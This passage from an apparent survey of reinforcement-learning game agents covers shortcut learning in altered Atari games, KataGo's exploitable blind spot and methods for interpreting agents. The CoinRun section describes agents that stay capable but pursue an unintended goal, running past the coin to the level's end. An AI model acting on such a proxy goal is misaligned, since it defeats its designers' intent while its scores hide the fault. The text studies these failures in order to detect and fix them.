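- In Kangaroo, the monkeys and falling coconuts that can kill the player are gone.
- In Frostbite, the ice blocks that the player jumps between are lined up and no longer move.
- In Space Invaders, the protective shields are one or three pixels further to the right.

In Pong, an agent can fail when the game is made easier. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is usually a good guide to the ball's height, and an agent can learn to use it to return shots. In one HackAtari variation, the opponent's paddle stops moving whenever the ball is heading towards the agent. This would hardly affect a person watching the ball, but an agent that depends on the paddle loses its guide. Earlier work that Blüml and colleagues cite found that hiding the opponent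 or changing its behaviour made agents play worse.

An agent can learn a rule that works in training only because two things usually occur together, and that fails when they don't. Researchers call this *shortcut learning*. The shortcut may not hurt the agent's results in normal play, so training doesn't remove it.

Blüml and colleagues tested DQN, some agents derived from it, and agents trained with two policy-gradient methods, PPO and IMPALA. The IMPALA agent had a more complex network than the rest. The researchers also tested agents that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of the raw picture. All the agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames, as DQN did in 2015. The researchers then ran them on about 30 variations of 17 games without further training, and every type of agent scored significantly lower overall than on the originals.

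In 15 of the games, the agents were compared with people on one variation each. IMPALA lost more than half of its score in 10 of the 15, and the other agents that worked from pixels did even worse. IMPALA's average across the variations was still above the human reference score, so a large drop does not always mean that an agent plays badly. The object-based agents coped well with changes of colour, but most still struggled when the gameplay changed. The best of them chose its actions with a decision tree, a series of simple yes-or-no tests, and lost less than 30% of its score in nine of the games.

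The researchers recruited roughly 130 people online, with at least eight for each game. Participants practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the variation for 15. Average scores rose in 13 games, often by a lot. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars but also increased the rewards. They fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze was different, but still much less than the agents' scores did. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the players may have been tired, or may have had the same problem as the agents, having learned routes that only worked in the original maze.

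This comparison favours people in two ways. They always played the variation last, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. They could also learn during those 15 minutes, while the agents' weights were fixed, so the experiment does not measure how quickly an agent would recover with further training. But learning during the test cannot explain why people and agents differ so sharply when the cars in Freeway stop. An agent that had learned to cross the road while avoiding moving cars should need no new skill to cross when they stand still. The paper's title, however, claims more than the experiment supports, since a footnote restricts "intelligence" to adapting to simplified games.

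### The coin at the end of the level

In Pong and Go, the trained agent becomes worse at the game. An agent can also keep its skill but use it for something its designers did not want. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple game where a character runs and jumps past monsters and other obstacles. OpenAI's researchers introduced it in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to test whether agents could cope with unfamiliar levels. A computer generates each level, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few. The character always starts at the far left, the coin is at the far right, and the agent earns a reward only by collecting the coin.

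Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on this game with PPO and then placed the coin at random. The agents still avoided obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ran past the coin. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent remains capable in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its reward was meant to teach. "Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour and does not imply that the agent wants anything.

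The training score could not have revealed the problem. Suppose one policy heads for the coin and another heads for the right-hand end of the level. In every training level, both reach the coin and earn 10 points. If R is the reward for getting the coin and R′ is an imagined reward for reaching the end, then

R = R′ in every training level, but R ≠ R′ once the coin has moved.

The two policies earn the same rewards, so the rewards don't favour the one that the designers intended. Training on more levels of the same kind would not help, because the coin would be at the end of those too. The network therefore learns whichever policy is easier to learn, and moving right is probably easier than recognising a coin and working out how to reach it.

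An agent can often collect the coin without aiming for it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.1% of them. A program that only moved or jumped to the right, without looking at the screen, collected it in 55.5%, because the coin is often on the way. The small difference could come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters. In one recorded level, the agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, although the coin was visible behind the agent.

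Langosco and colleagues also found that their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that ignores it would. The coin may therefore have had some influence on the agents, even when it had always been at the end of the level during training. They also found that one output of the network, the policy, had learned to move right, while the other, the value estimate, depended on a particular location in the level. Saying that "the agent's goal is to go right" describes the behaviour well enough but simplifies what the network learned.

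The problem is easy to fix when the designer knows what to vary. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a separate replication in which the agent learned to find coins anywhere after training with the coin placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level. Armstrong and colleagues, two of whom work for Aligned AI, tried to solve the problem without rewards from the new levels. Their program produced two possible goals, a person chose the right one, and after further training the agent collected 71.7% of the coins. Their algorithm is proprietary, so other researchers cannot easily check how well it works elsewhere.

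Other ambiguities are harder to foresee. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. The training reward did not distinguish between seeking a line and seeking something yellow, and the designers might not have noticed the ambiguity.

### Do such failures matter if they are rare?

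One reply is that an agent will hardly ever meet these strange situations. Cyclic groups are very rare in normal Go. People had used KataGo as an opponent and a teacher for about three years before the attack, and Wang and colleagues know of no one who exploited the weakness in that time. Suppose cyclic groups appeared in one game in 10,000 and KataGo lost all of those games. Against an equal opponent, its average score would fall by 0.005 percentage points, or about 0.03 Elo points, which is too little for any ordinary match to detect. A professional who uses KataGo to study openings can reasonably ignore a flaw that rare.

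But how often a position comes up depends on who is choosing the moves. The adversary set up a ring, or something close to one, even in the games it lost, and an informed human can aim for one in every game. For an agent without an opponent, it depends on where people use the agent. The displaced coin was rare only because the training levels never included it, and it would be normal in a version of the game that placed the coin at random.

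Another reply is that people have blind spots too. Champions blunder, and the human players in the HackAtari study did worse in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze. Nobody can test a grandmaster for weaknesses over a million games without the grandmaster learning from them, so people may be easier to exploit than they appear. Demanding that a program never make a mistake would be unreasonable.

Tseng and colleagues propose a fairer standard, which is whether someone of ordinary skill would consistently do better than the program if they took over at a moment chosen by an all-knowing observer, without being told what happens next. KataGo's loss of ring-shaped groups meets this standard because an amateur would save them almost every time, whereas AlphaGo's loss to Lee Sedol does not, because it took a champion's move to expose the problem. People can also change their play after losing to a trick once,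 while KataGo's weights stay the same until someone retrains it. The comparison with human blind spots is therefore a fair warning against expecting perfection, but KataGo's failure is not an ordinary human one.

KataGo is still far stronger than any professional in the positions that normal play produces. A high score is good evidence that what an agent has learned works in situations like those where it earned the score. But it does not show which of two rules the agent follows if both lead to equally good results there, such as following the ball and following the opponent's paddle. To find out, researchers have to think of a situation in which the rules lead to different actions and test the agent in it. Even then, passing the test rules out only the alternatives it was designed to detect. An agent that finds coins anywhere in a level may be responding to their shape, their colour or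 some other feature that nobody has varied yet.

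## Why are these agents hard to understand, and is that the price of their strength?

Testing an agent in altered games can expose a shortcut, but somebody has to suspect the shortcut first. Reading the agent's rules directly from its network would be better. Anyone with a copy of KataGo can print all its weights, and its activations in any position, but these numbers are not sorted into rules or ideas.

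### A chess rule and its counterpart in a network

Chess players like to put a rook on an open file, a column without pawns, because it can move freely there. A hand-written evaluation function like Deep Blue's might encode this preference as a bonus of 0.2 pawns for each such rook. A programmer can find the line of code that adds the bonus, see when it applies, and set it to zero without changing any other term.

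A network trained by self-play has probably also learned to value rooks on open files, since they help to win games, but no single weight corresponds to the bonus a programmer would write for them. Some weights in the early layers may help to detect pawns on a file, and later ones may combine that with the rook's position. The same weights may also help to judge pawn structure and king safety. The closest equivalent to the bonus is a pattern of activations that tends to appear when a rook is on an open file, and researchers have to compare many positions to find it. The pattern might add a lot to the evaluation in one position and nothing in another where the players are about to exchange rooks. Removing the weights that produce it could also disturb judgements unrelated to rooks.

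Wang and colleagues had this problem when they studied KataGo's losses to rings of stones, because the channels they linked to the rings had no labels.

### One unit, several meanings

Going through the network unit by unit and naming each one often fails, because a single unit can respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is that a network can represent more features than it has units, which researchers call *superposition*. Suppose two units have to keep track of three facts about a chess position, and their activations can be negative. The network could use these pairs of activations:

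- A pawn is about to promote: (1, 0)
- The king is in check: (−0.5, 0.87)
- A bishop is trapped: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a fact, a later layer multiplies the current activations by that fact's pair, adds the two products, and treats a negative total as zero. If a pawn is about to promote and the other two facts are false, the total for the pawn is 1 and the totals for the check and the bishop are both −0.5, so the later layer correctly gets a 1 and two zeros. If the king is also in check, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the totals for the pawn and the check are both about 0.5 instead of 1. This works well if the facts rarely occur together, and it uses one fewer unit.

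It also makes the units nearly impossible to name. The first unit responds to all three facts, and the second becomes more active for a check and less active for a trapped bishop. The network still represents all three features, but only as combinations of units. Researchers have developed methods for separating such mixtures and have used them to find sparse features in Leela Chess Zero, each active in only a few positions.

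### Ideas without names and reasons out of sight

Even when researchers have isolated a feature, people may have no word for it. AlphaGo Zero trained without human games and was never taught terms such as "ladder" or "territory". Some of what it learned matches human ideas, presumably because those ideas describe the game well, but it could also have learned to recognise a kind of danger that no Go book describes. Human game records would not have given names to the features it learned, because they contain people's moves and not their reasons, but they might have made the network more likely to draw the distinctions that people draw.

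The reason for a move may also lie far in the future. In Go, a capturing sequence called a ladder can zigzag across the whole board, and a stone in its path lets the threatened group escape. A strong player may put a stone there long before anyone starts the ladder, when it looks pointless to someone considering only its immediate surroundings. A value network may rate the position highly, but it outputs a single number, such as 0.7, without the sequence of moves that makes the stone useful. We can't tell from that number whether the network computed something about the sequence or learned that stones in such places tend to go with wins.

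Tree search is hard to understand for a different reason. Each step is explicit, but there are far too many for a person to follow. In its first match against Stockfish, AlphaZero examined about 4.8 million positions per move. A program can display the line of play that its search visited most, and chess players find this helpful, but that line leaves out the replies that made other moves look bad. If the program chooses a quiet king move over winning a pawn, the reason might be one strong reply somewhere in the lines that follow the capture. The search also gets its evaluations from the network, so the full program is hard to understand in every way that the network alone is.

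Games make these agents easier to study in other ways. Researchers can replay a position exactly, move one stone and see what changes. They can check a suspected mistake with a much longer search or, in chess endgames with few pieces, with tables of perfect play. In Atari games, the console's memory gives the positions of the ball and the paddles, so researchers don't have to guess what the agent could have seen. A network that recommends films offers no such checks, because nobody knows what the best recommendation would have been.

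### Are the agents opaque because they are so large?

People often say these agents are hard to understand because their networks are large or complex. The table gives approximate numbers of weights for five agents. The figures for DQN and AlphaGo Zero follow from the sizes of their layers. In DQN, for example, connecting the 3,136 outputs of the last convolutional layer to the 512 units of the next layer alone takes about 1.6 million weights.

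| Agent | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon, raw-board version | 8,000 | Equalled a network trained on expert games |
| DQN | 1.7 million | 0% to 2,539% on the human-normalised scale, depending on the game |
| Generals.io agent | 15 million | Beat the best human player |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day version | 46 million | Superhuman with search |
| OpenAI Five | 159 million | Beat the world champions in a reduced game |

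Network size is a poor guide to strength across games. DQN's scores varied widely even though its network was nearly identical in every game. Search added more than 2,000 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero without adding any weights. Within one game, a larger network will often play better if it is trained enough, but comparing a Go program with a Dota 2 team reveals little about how size affects strength.

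Size alone does not explain why these agents are hard to understand, either. TD-Gammon had the same number of weights throughout training, yet it was easy to understand early on and became hard to follow only once the effect of one checker depended on the others. Deep Blue's evaluation function recognised about 8,000 features, roughly as many as TD-Gammon had weights, but people had chosen each one for a reason they could state.

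Size only partly explains why these agents are hard to understand. A network becomes opaque when its parts depend heavily on one another and have no agreed meaning, which can happen with a few thousand weights. Having more weights makes the problem worse, because nobody could read 159 million of them even if each had a known meaning.

### Turning a network into a decision tree

Researchers can also train a policy that people can read to imitate the network, instead of interpreting the network itself. This is called *distillation*. The readable policy is often a decision tree, which starts with a test such as "is the ball above the middle of the screen?", continues with another test that depends on the answer, and ends in an action.

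The obvious way to turn a network into a decision tree is to record the network's games and fit the tree to its choices, but the resulting tree can play badly. Its small mistakes lead it into situations that the network never reached, for which it has no examples. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) gives an example from Pong, where a perfect score is 21, using trees capped at a size of 80. One tree learned only from the network's games, and another also practised. They matched the network's choices about equally well, but the first scored −7.6 and the second scored 21.0.

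Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced an algorithm called VIPER that lets the tree practise:

1. The network plays some games, and the program fits a tree to its choices.
2. The tree plays, and the program records what the network would have done in every situation the tree reaches.
3. The program fits a new tree to all the records so far, concentrating on situations where a mistake would be costly.
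4. It repeats the last two steps many times and keeps the best tree.

The importance of a state s in the third step is

V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the network's value for the state and the minimum runs over all actions a. This is how much the agent stands to lose by choosing the worst action. In the Pong rally from DQN's 2015 results, every action was worth about 0.7 while the ball was far away, so the importance was close to zero. If "up" is still worth 0.7 when the ball arrives and "down" is worth −0.9, the importance is 1.6. The tree can then spend its limited number of tests on the moments that decide the rally.

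For Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of ten games each. The table lists the smallest tree that reached each score, with and without the weighting by importance. Nodes include tests and final actions.

| Pong score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes without weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

The 769-node tree matched the DQN used to train it, but it was six times as large as a tree that scored one point less. An almost perfect player is therefore much easier to read than a perfect one.

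The tree also had an easier task than DQN because it did not have to interpret the screen. It received the position and velocity of the ball and the position and motion of its own paddle, but nothing about the opponent's paddle, which some Pong agents use as a guide to the ball. If DQN relied on that paddle, the tree chose similar actions for different reasons, and reading it would not give a faithful explanation of how DQN plays.

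A tree makes it possible to prove how an agent will behave. Bastani and colleagues also trained a network on a toy version of Pong, with one paddle and no opponent, and distilled it into a 31-node tree. The tree played perfectly in 50 test games, but a program that checks logical formulas found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree could miss the ball. The researchers added one test at the top of the tree, ran the check again, and proved in under five seconds that the corrected tree would never lose. The original network handled that starting position correctly, so distillation had introduced the flaw. But the researchers had no way of proving that the network had no other flaws.

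### Policies written as programs

A decision tree that tests one number at a time needs many tests to compare two numbers. To move the paddle towards the ball, it might check whether the ball is above line 80 and the paddle below it, then check the same for line 90, and so on. A single test would be enough if the tree could use the difference between the two heights.

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) presents INTERPRETER, a method that uses such differences. It distils a network into a tree, then writes the tree as a short Python program of if-else statements. With at most 64 nodes, these programs scored at least as well as the original networks on six of eight Atari games. On Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders, 16 nodes were enough. On Tennis, where the player moves in two directions, even 64 were too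 few. Trees of these sizes that could test only one number at a time fell well short of the networks' scores. VIPER's weighting by importance made no clear difference on the original Atari Pong, which contradicts the large saving that Bastani and colleagues reported, though the two teams used different kinds of tree.

The programs are easy to correct. In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine and is supposed to rescue divers, but most of the reward comes from shooting enemies. Neither the network nor its program learned to bring divers to the surface. The researchers added one line that sends the submarine up once it has picked up a diver. This raised the share of cases in which it saved at least one diver from 18.6% to 98.5%. In Pong, they changed one of the program's six tests to use the height of the ball instead of the height of the opponent's paddle. The program then also coped with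 an opponent that stops moving after it returns the ball.

Nineteen machine learning practitioners compared INTERPRETER's Pong policy with policies from three other readable methods and rated it the easiest to understand. This is modest evidence because they were specialists, the game was simple, and they gave ratings rather than predicting what the policy would do in new situations.

### Agents built on objects and concepts

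People can follow an agent's rules only if they understand the inputs. A rule such as "if pixel 4,317 is bright, move up" is explicit but useless as an explanation. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents called SCoBots, which avoid this problem by working in stages with named quantities. The agent starts with a list of objects and their positions. Fixed formulas compute relations between them, such as distance and speed. A small network learns to choose actions from these quantities, and VIPER turns the network into a decision tree. In the downhill game Skiing, the agent steered right in one situation because the left-hand flag was more than 15 pixels away from the player horizontally.

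SCoBots scored at least as well as ordinary pixel-based agents on all nine Atari games tested, and slightly better on five. But they had considerable help. They got almost perfect object positions from the console's memory, and people removed concepts they considered irrelevant and, in some games, added rewards. In Skiing, the extra rewards brought SCoBots up to human level, while the pixel-based agents and the SCoBots without human guidance both did worse than random play. All the agents also trained for only 20 million frames, so the pixel-based agents were not an especially strong baseline.

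When Delfosse and colleagues removed the ready-made relations, such as the distance between two objects, the tree-based agents got worse in six games. Agents that kept a network for choosing actions got noticeably worse in only one, because a network can work out a distance from two positions by itself. The result is then hidden somewhere in its activations, without a label.

The approach also depends on someone knowing which objects matter. In Ms. Pac-Man, a list of ghosts and fruit leaves out the maze walls, and a Seaquest agent cannot learn to come up for air if nobody includes the oxygen gauge. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) replaces the supplied object positions with an object detector that learns without labelled pictures. The agent then needs less outside help, but it also acts on any errors the detector makes.

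### When does a readable policy stop being readable?

A person can trace a single decision through a decision tree or read the whole tree. In a balanced tree with 1,024 possible endings, tracing a decision takes ten tests, while reading the whole tree means going through 1,023. A small neural network may fit on a page, but tracing even one decision means working through nearly all of it.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, compared the readability of trees and networks. They distilled about 40,000 policies, wrote each as a plain list of operations in Python, and used the time per decision and the length of the file as proxies for human effort. Trees were more readable than networks when measured by time per decision, but small networks could be more readable than trees with a similar number of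 parameters when measured by length. Whether trees are more interpretable than networks can therefore depend on the measure, and neither measure tests whether a person has understood the policy.

There is also no agreed size at which a tree becomes unreadable. The INTERPRETER team considered VIPER's larger trees too big for a person to follow and limited its own to 64 nodes. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) began with trees of up to 1,024 endings and cut away branches that the policy rarely used, as long as the reward did not fall too far. Their experiments used control tasks instead of games. In one version of LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, the full tree earned 90% of its teacher's reward. With 126 endings it earned 62%, but with 32 it earned 78%. The rewards varied so much between attempts that the rise may be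 chance, but a tree small enough for a person to read still earned most of the teacher's reward. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that a larger tree with clear tests may be easier to understand than a smaller one with obscure tests.

Formulas have the same problem. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) approximates agents for Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner with trees and linear formulas. One Ms. Pac-Man formula adds up eight numbered inputs, with weights such as 0.000277 and −0.0083. The arithmetic is easy, but to understand why the agent turned left, a reader still has to find out what each input stands for and why it has that weight.

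### Does readability cost strength?

There is a simple argument that it must. Let J(π) be the average reward of a policy π. Readable policies are a subset of all policies, so

best J(π) among readable policies ≤ best J(π) among all policies

This is always true, but the gap could be zero, and training does not necessarily find the best policy of either kind. In cart-pole, a standard exercise in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, Bastani and colleagues used a trained network as a teacher and obtained a perfect score of 200 from a tree with a single test. An older method that trained trees directly, without such a teacher, reached only 104.3 after 200,000 practice runs, so it missed a perfect readable policy that existed. Networks may owe part of their advantage to being easier to train, so a strong network does not prove that the task needs one.

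Some readable policies did better than their teachers. Ringer and Tokic report that one LunarLander network scored 149 points and the tree distilled from it scored 233. In the 2025 study by Kohler and colleagues, the policies that solved Pong were all fairly readable, and the more complicated ones did worse. Both results may be because a simple policy can memorise fewer quirks of its training examples. The results also depend on the teacher, since a tree can easily beat a network that has not learned the task well.

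Researchers have also made networks a little more transparent without lowering their scores. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2018), in *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents*, added a component that assigns an importance to each region of the screen before the agent chooses an action. They report that this raised the agent's scores and showed which regions it used. But knowing which regions mattered is much less than knowing the rule the agent used to choose its action, so this does not show that a fully readable agent would be as strong.

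The case that readable policies are weaker rests on harder tasks. None of the policies in the 2025 study reached the 2,000 points that counted as solving Seaquest, a game the researchers described with 180 numbers, compared with 20 for Pong. A year earlier, INTERPRETER's programs had roughly matched their teacher's score on Seaquest, but matching a mediocre teacher is easier than reaching a fixed score. On simulated robots, Ringer and Tokic's trees scored 5,023 to the network's 8,898 on HalfCheetah and 1,815 to its 3,917 on Walker2d. Larger trees might close some of the gap, since VIPER reached 96% of its own teacher's score on half-cheetah, but its tree had 9,757 nodes, too many to be readable.

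Most of these comparisons test agents on the game they trained on, which can make the loss of strength from using a readable policy look larger than it is. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) report that agents trained with PPO averaged 16.0 in ordinary Pong but −12.6 against the opponent that stops moving. Agents trained on the altered game averaged 18.1, so that version was no harder to learn. Much of the first group's score apparently came from the shortcut. A readable policy that followed the ball but scored a few points less in ordinary Pong would play better in any version where the shortcut fails.

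In chess, readable rules are still very weak on their own. In *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, Krishnan and Martens (2022) took seven patterns that an older program had learned as logical rules, including pins and forks (moves that attack the king and another piece at once), and used each one to suggest moves. They tested the rules on 325,830 positions from online games and measured how much worse the suggestions were than the best moves according to Stockfish 14. All seven rules did worse than random legal moves, with error scores from 339 to 748, compared with 328. When they instead scored the moves with Maia, a network trained to play like a human beginner, five of the seven rules did better than random.

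Krishnan and Martens conclude that the rules resemble a beginner's play, but the Stockfish result suggests they are worse than that. The comparison is slightly unfair to the rules, because each was scored only in positions where it applied, and mistakes may do more damage when checks and forks are available. But a rule that recommends every fork will also recommend forks that lose a piece. The seven rules are also not a complete policy, since they don't specify which rule to follow when several apply or what to play when none does.

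Stockfish itself is better evidence on whether chess programs must be hard to understand to be strong. For years it used an evaluation function that people had written and could read, and it was far stronger than any human, although its search was much too large to follow. Superhuman chess therefore did not require an opaque evaluation, but the strongest chess programs, Stockfish included, now use one. No Go program with a hand-written evaluation ever reached professional strength, so nobody knows how much weaker a readable Go program would have to be.

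## What do heat maps of the screen reveal about a decision?

A *saliency map* is a heat map laid over the game screen, brightest where a change to the picture would change the network's output most. It is a way to study the original network, whereas distillation replaces the network with something simpler that people can read. A bright patch shows where the network gets information but not what rule it applies to that information, and most of the disagreement about these maps comes from this limitation.

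### Blurring the screen one patch at a time

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, introduced a method that removes a little information at a time:

1. Run the network on the current frame and record its output for every action.
2. Blur a small patch of the frame, most strongly in the middle. If the ball is there, it becomes a smudge and its exact position is uncertain.
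3. Run the network again, leaving all the earlier frames unchanged.
4. Score the patch by half the squared change in the output.
5. Repeat this across the screen and colour each patch by its score.

A simpler method covers the patch with a grey square, but the square adds its own edges and, in Pong, might look like a paddle.

The outputs in the first step are *logits*, the raw numbers that the network converts into probabilities. An action's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its logit. If z is the logit of an action on the original frame and z′ the logit on the blurred one, the score is

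S = ½ Σ (z − z′)²

summed over all actions. Suppose a Pong agent can only move up or down, and its logits are 2 for up and 0 for down, which makes the probability of "up" 0.88. Blurring the ball changes both logits to 1, so the probability falls to 0.5. The patch scores ½ × (1² + 1²) = 1. Blurring the points display changes the logits to 1.9 and 0.1, which barely affects the probability, and that patch scores only 0.01.

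Suppose blurring a third patch changes the logits to 4 and 2. Its score is ½ × (2² + 2²) = 4, which makes it the brightest of the three. But the probability of "up" is still 0.88, because it depends only on the difference between the logits. A bright patch may therefore have no effect on the choice. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because the maps came out sharper.

*Explain Your Move* (2019) reports a related problem in chess, where earlier methods highlighted pieces that had nothing to do with the move being explained. Its method, SARFA, makes a separate map for each move. In one position, the map for a queen move highlights a pawn that the move protects, but the maps for two other moves do not.

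### What the maps suggested

Greydanus and colleagues applied their method to agents that had learned Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. Each agent's network produced both a policy and a value estimate, so they made a separate map for each output.

In Breakout, DQN had already learned to dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks. Greydanus and colleagues expected the value map to be bright at promising places for a tunnel from early in the game. Instead, the map was fairly dark until the far left of the wall suddenly lit up and stayed bright for the next 70 frames. They concluded that the agent switches into a "tunneling mode".

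The Pong agent won over 95% of its games, often with a shot the built-in opponent could not return. After watching it play, the researchers thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But as the ball approached, the heat map highlighted the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. The researchers took this as evidence that the agent had learned a precise series of movements that worked against one predictable opponent.

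Another possible reason the ball was dark is that the network was recurrent and could still have had the ball's path in its memory, since the method blurs only the current frame. When Greydanus and colleagues shrank the numbers in that memory by 1%, the policy changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. This fits the memory explanation, although they caution that any disturbance might have a large effect at that moment.

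The researchers' best evidence comes from an experiment in which they knew which agents had a shortcut. They trained new agents to imitate a strong player and added a few pixels at the top of the screen that indicated the player's most likely action. A control group got random pixels in the same place. Both groups played at or above the human baseline, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. The heat maps clearly distinguished the groups in all three games, because the added pixels were bright on the maps of the agents that could use them. The method can therefore expose a shortcut that depends on one small part of the screen.

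The maps also helped researchers find a fault in a weak Ms. Pac-Man agent. The ghosts were dark on the maps, so the researchers checked the rewards and noticed that the agent lost no points when a ghost caught it.

### Turning the claims into experiments

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, asked how often researchers had checked such interpretations. They went through 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that relied on saliency maps, spread over 11 of the papers. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Eight of the 46 were from Greydanus and colleagues, who had not tested any of the eight. (The list does not include the planted pixels.)

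Some claims based on heat maps were too vague to test. Yang and colleagues, whose Atari agent itself marked the important regions of the screen, wrote that the agent "celebrates in advance" when it is about to reach its target in a racing game. Atrey and colleagues also objected to a claim that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy, since it is hard to think of an observation that would prove this wrong.

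They tested clearer claims using a version of the Atari games in which researchers can move any object. They trained their own agents, so their results do not directly refute others' findings about different networks.

If a bright tunnel on a heat map of Breakout means that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, a tunnel should be bright wherever it is. Atrey and colleagues shifted the wall sideways, and the tunnel became dimmer when it moved left and brighter when it moved right. When they reflected the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, the pattern did not follow the tunnel to the other side. The brightness evidently depended on location, which rules out a general rule about tunnels as the explanation of the map. The agent may still have learned to use a tunnel in one particular place, and the test measured brightness, not where the agent sent the ball.

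In the maze game Amidar, heat maps often showed the score as brightly as the player's own character. The game always responds identically to the same actions, so the agent might use the score to tell how far along a memorised route it is. Researchers tested whether the score mattered by changing only the displayed number, for instance by freezing it or replacing it with random values. The agent's rewards changed, typically because it died early, which confirmed that the display mattered. But the display stayed about equally bright whether the agent's play suffered a little or a lot, so a person who saw only the maps could not have told which change was harmful.

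In Amidar, enemies close to the player looked brighter on the heat maps, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby danger. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the blurring method gave correlations between distance and brightness of −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies, so closer ones were slightly brighter. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies directly, the correlations were scattered around zero, from −0.13 to 0.13. They write that there was no correlation even in ordinary play, though their own figures show a weak one. Still, the experiment gives hardly any support to the idea that distance caused the brightness.

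They conclude, reasonably given their experiments, that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes the use of these maps for game agents as mainly exploratory, and identifies only two studies that analysed them systematically. One compared PPO agents with people playing Atari games. As the agents trained, their maps came to resemble where people looked, and their scores improved.

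### From pixels to objects in CoinRun

A heat map of the screen also has no labels. In 2020 a team at OpenAI looked inside a network for features that correspond to objects. The network played CoinRun, the game in which other agents later ran past the coin when it was not in its usual place. The team's agent trained for about 2 billion steps. It received one small picture at a time and had no memory, so the game showed the agent's speed through the shade of two squares in the corner of the picture.

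The only reward was for collecting the coin, so the network's value estimate was roughly its chance of completing the level. The team used *attribution* to divide this estimate among the activations of a hidden layer, the third of the network's five convolutional layers. Each activation's share is

attribution = activation × average sensitivity

where the sensitivity is how much the value changes for a small change in that activation. The average is taken while all the layer's activations grow together from zero to their actual size.

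Suppose one activation responds to coins and is currently 2. The value rises by 0.3 as the activation grows from 0 to 1, then stays level. A small change at 2 has no effect, so the coin would look irrelevant in a simple sensitivity test. But the average sensitivity between 0 and 2 is 0.15, which gives the coin a share of 2 × 0.15 = 0.3, the full rise. A hazard usually gets a negative share. All the shares add up to the difference between the actual value and the value the network would produce if every activation in the layer were zero.

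The layer has 32 channels, which is too many to inspect frame by frame. The team therefore used *non-negative matrix factorisation*, which describes a table of numbers as sums of a few recurring patterns. If channels 3 and 7 tend to contribute together when a coin is in view, and channel 12 contributes when there is a buzzsaw, the method should find one pattern for channels 3 and 7 and another for channel 12. The researchers then looked at the parts of the screen where each pattern was strongest and gave it a name, such as "coin", "buzzsaw" or "enemy moving left".

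Most patterns consisted almost entirely of one channel, so units with several meanings were less of a problem here than they might have been. However, the coin pattern also responded to the squares in the corner when the agent was moving right at full speed.

The agent failed a level about once in 200 attempts, and the team could usually work out why by showing the patterns as coloured circles over the game. In one case, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent had no memory of the buzzsaw, so it drifted too far to the right, and the buzzsaw reappeared too late to avoid. The team explained these failures after they happened and chose its examples by hand.

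The value estimate also had brief errors. A curved yellow-brown shape in the background triggered the coin pattern, and the estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98%. Another time, the buzzsaw pattern responded to the agent's own crouching figure, and the estimate fell from 94% to 85%. Both errors passed too quickly to affect the agent's behaviour.

### Making the agent blind to buzzsaws

The team tested its labels by editing the network. If the buzzsaw pattern carries information about buzzsaws, removing it should make the agent run into them and leave its other skills intact. The researchers removed the pattern by changing the next layer's weights so that the layer ignored it. For a pattern made of one channel, this means setting that channel's outgoing weights to zero. The table shows the share of 10,000 levels that each version failed because of each hazard.

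| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw pattern removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy pattern removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original network, buzzsaws made invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw pattern made deaths from buzzsaws about 34 times as common and hardly changed deaths from other causes. The second edit also increased deaths from enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can turn around. These edits provide much stronger evidence than a heat map because the team predicted what would go wrong and then caused it.

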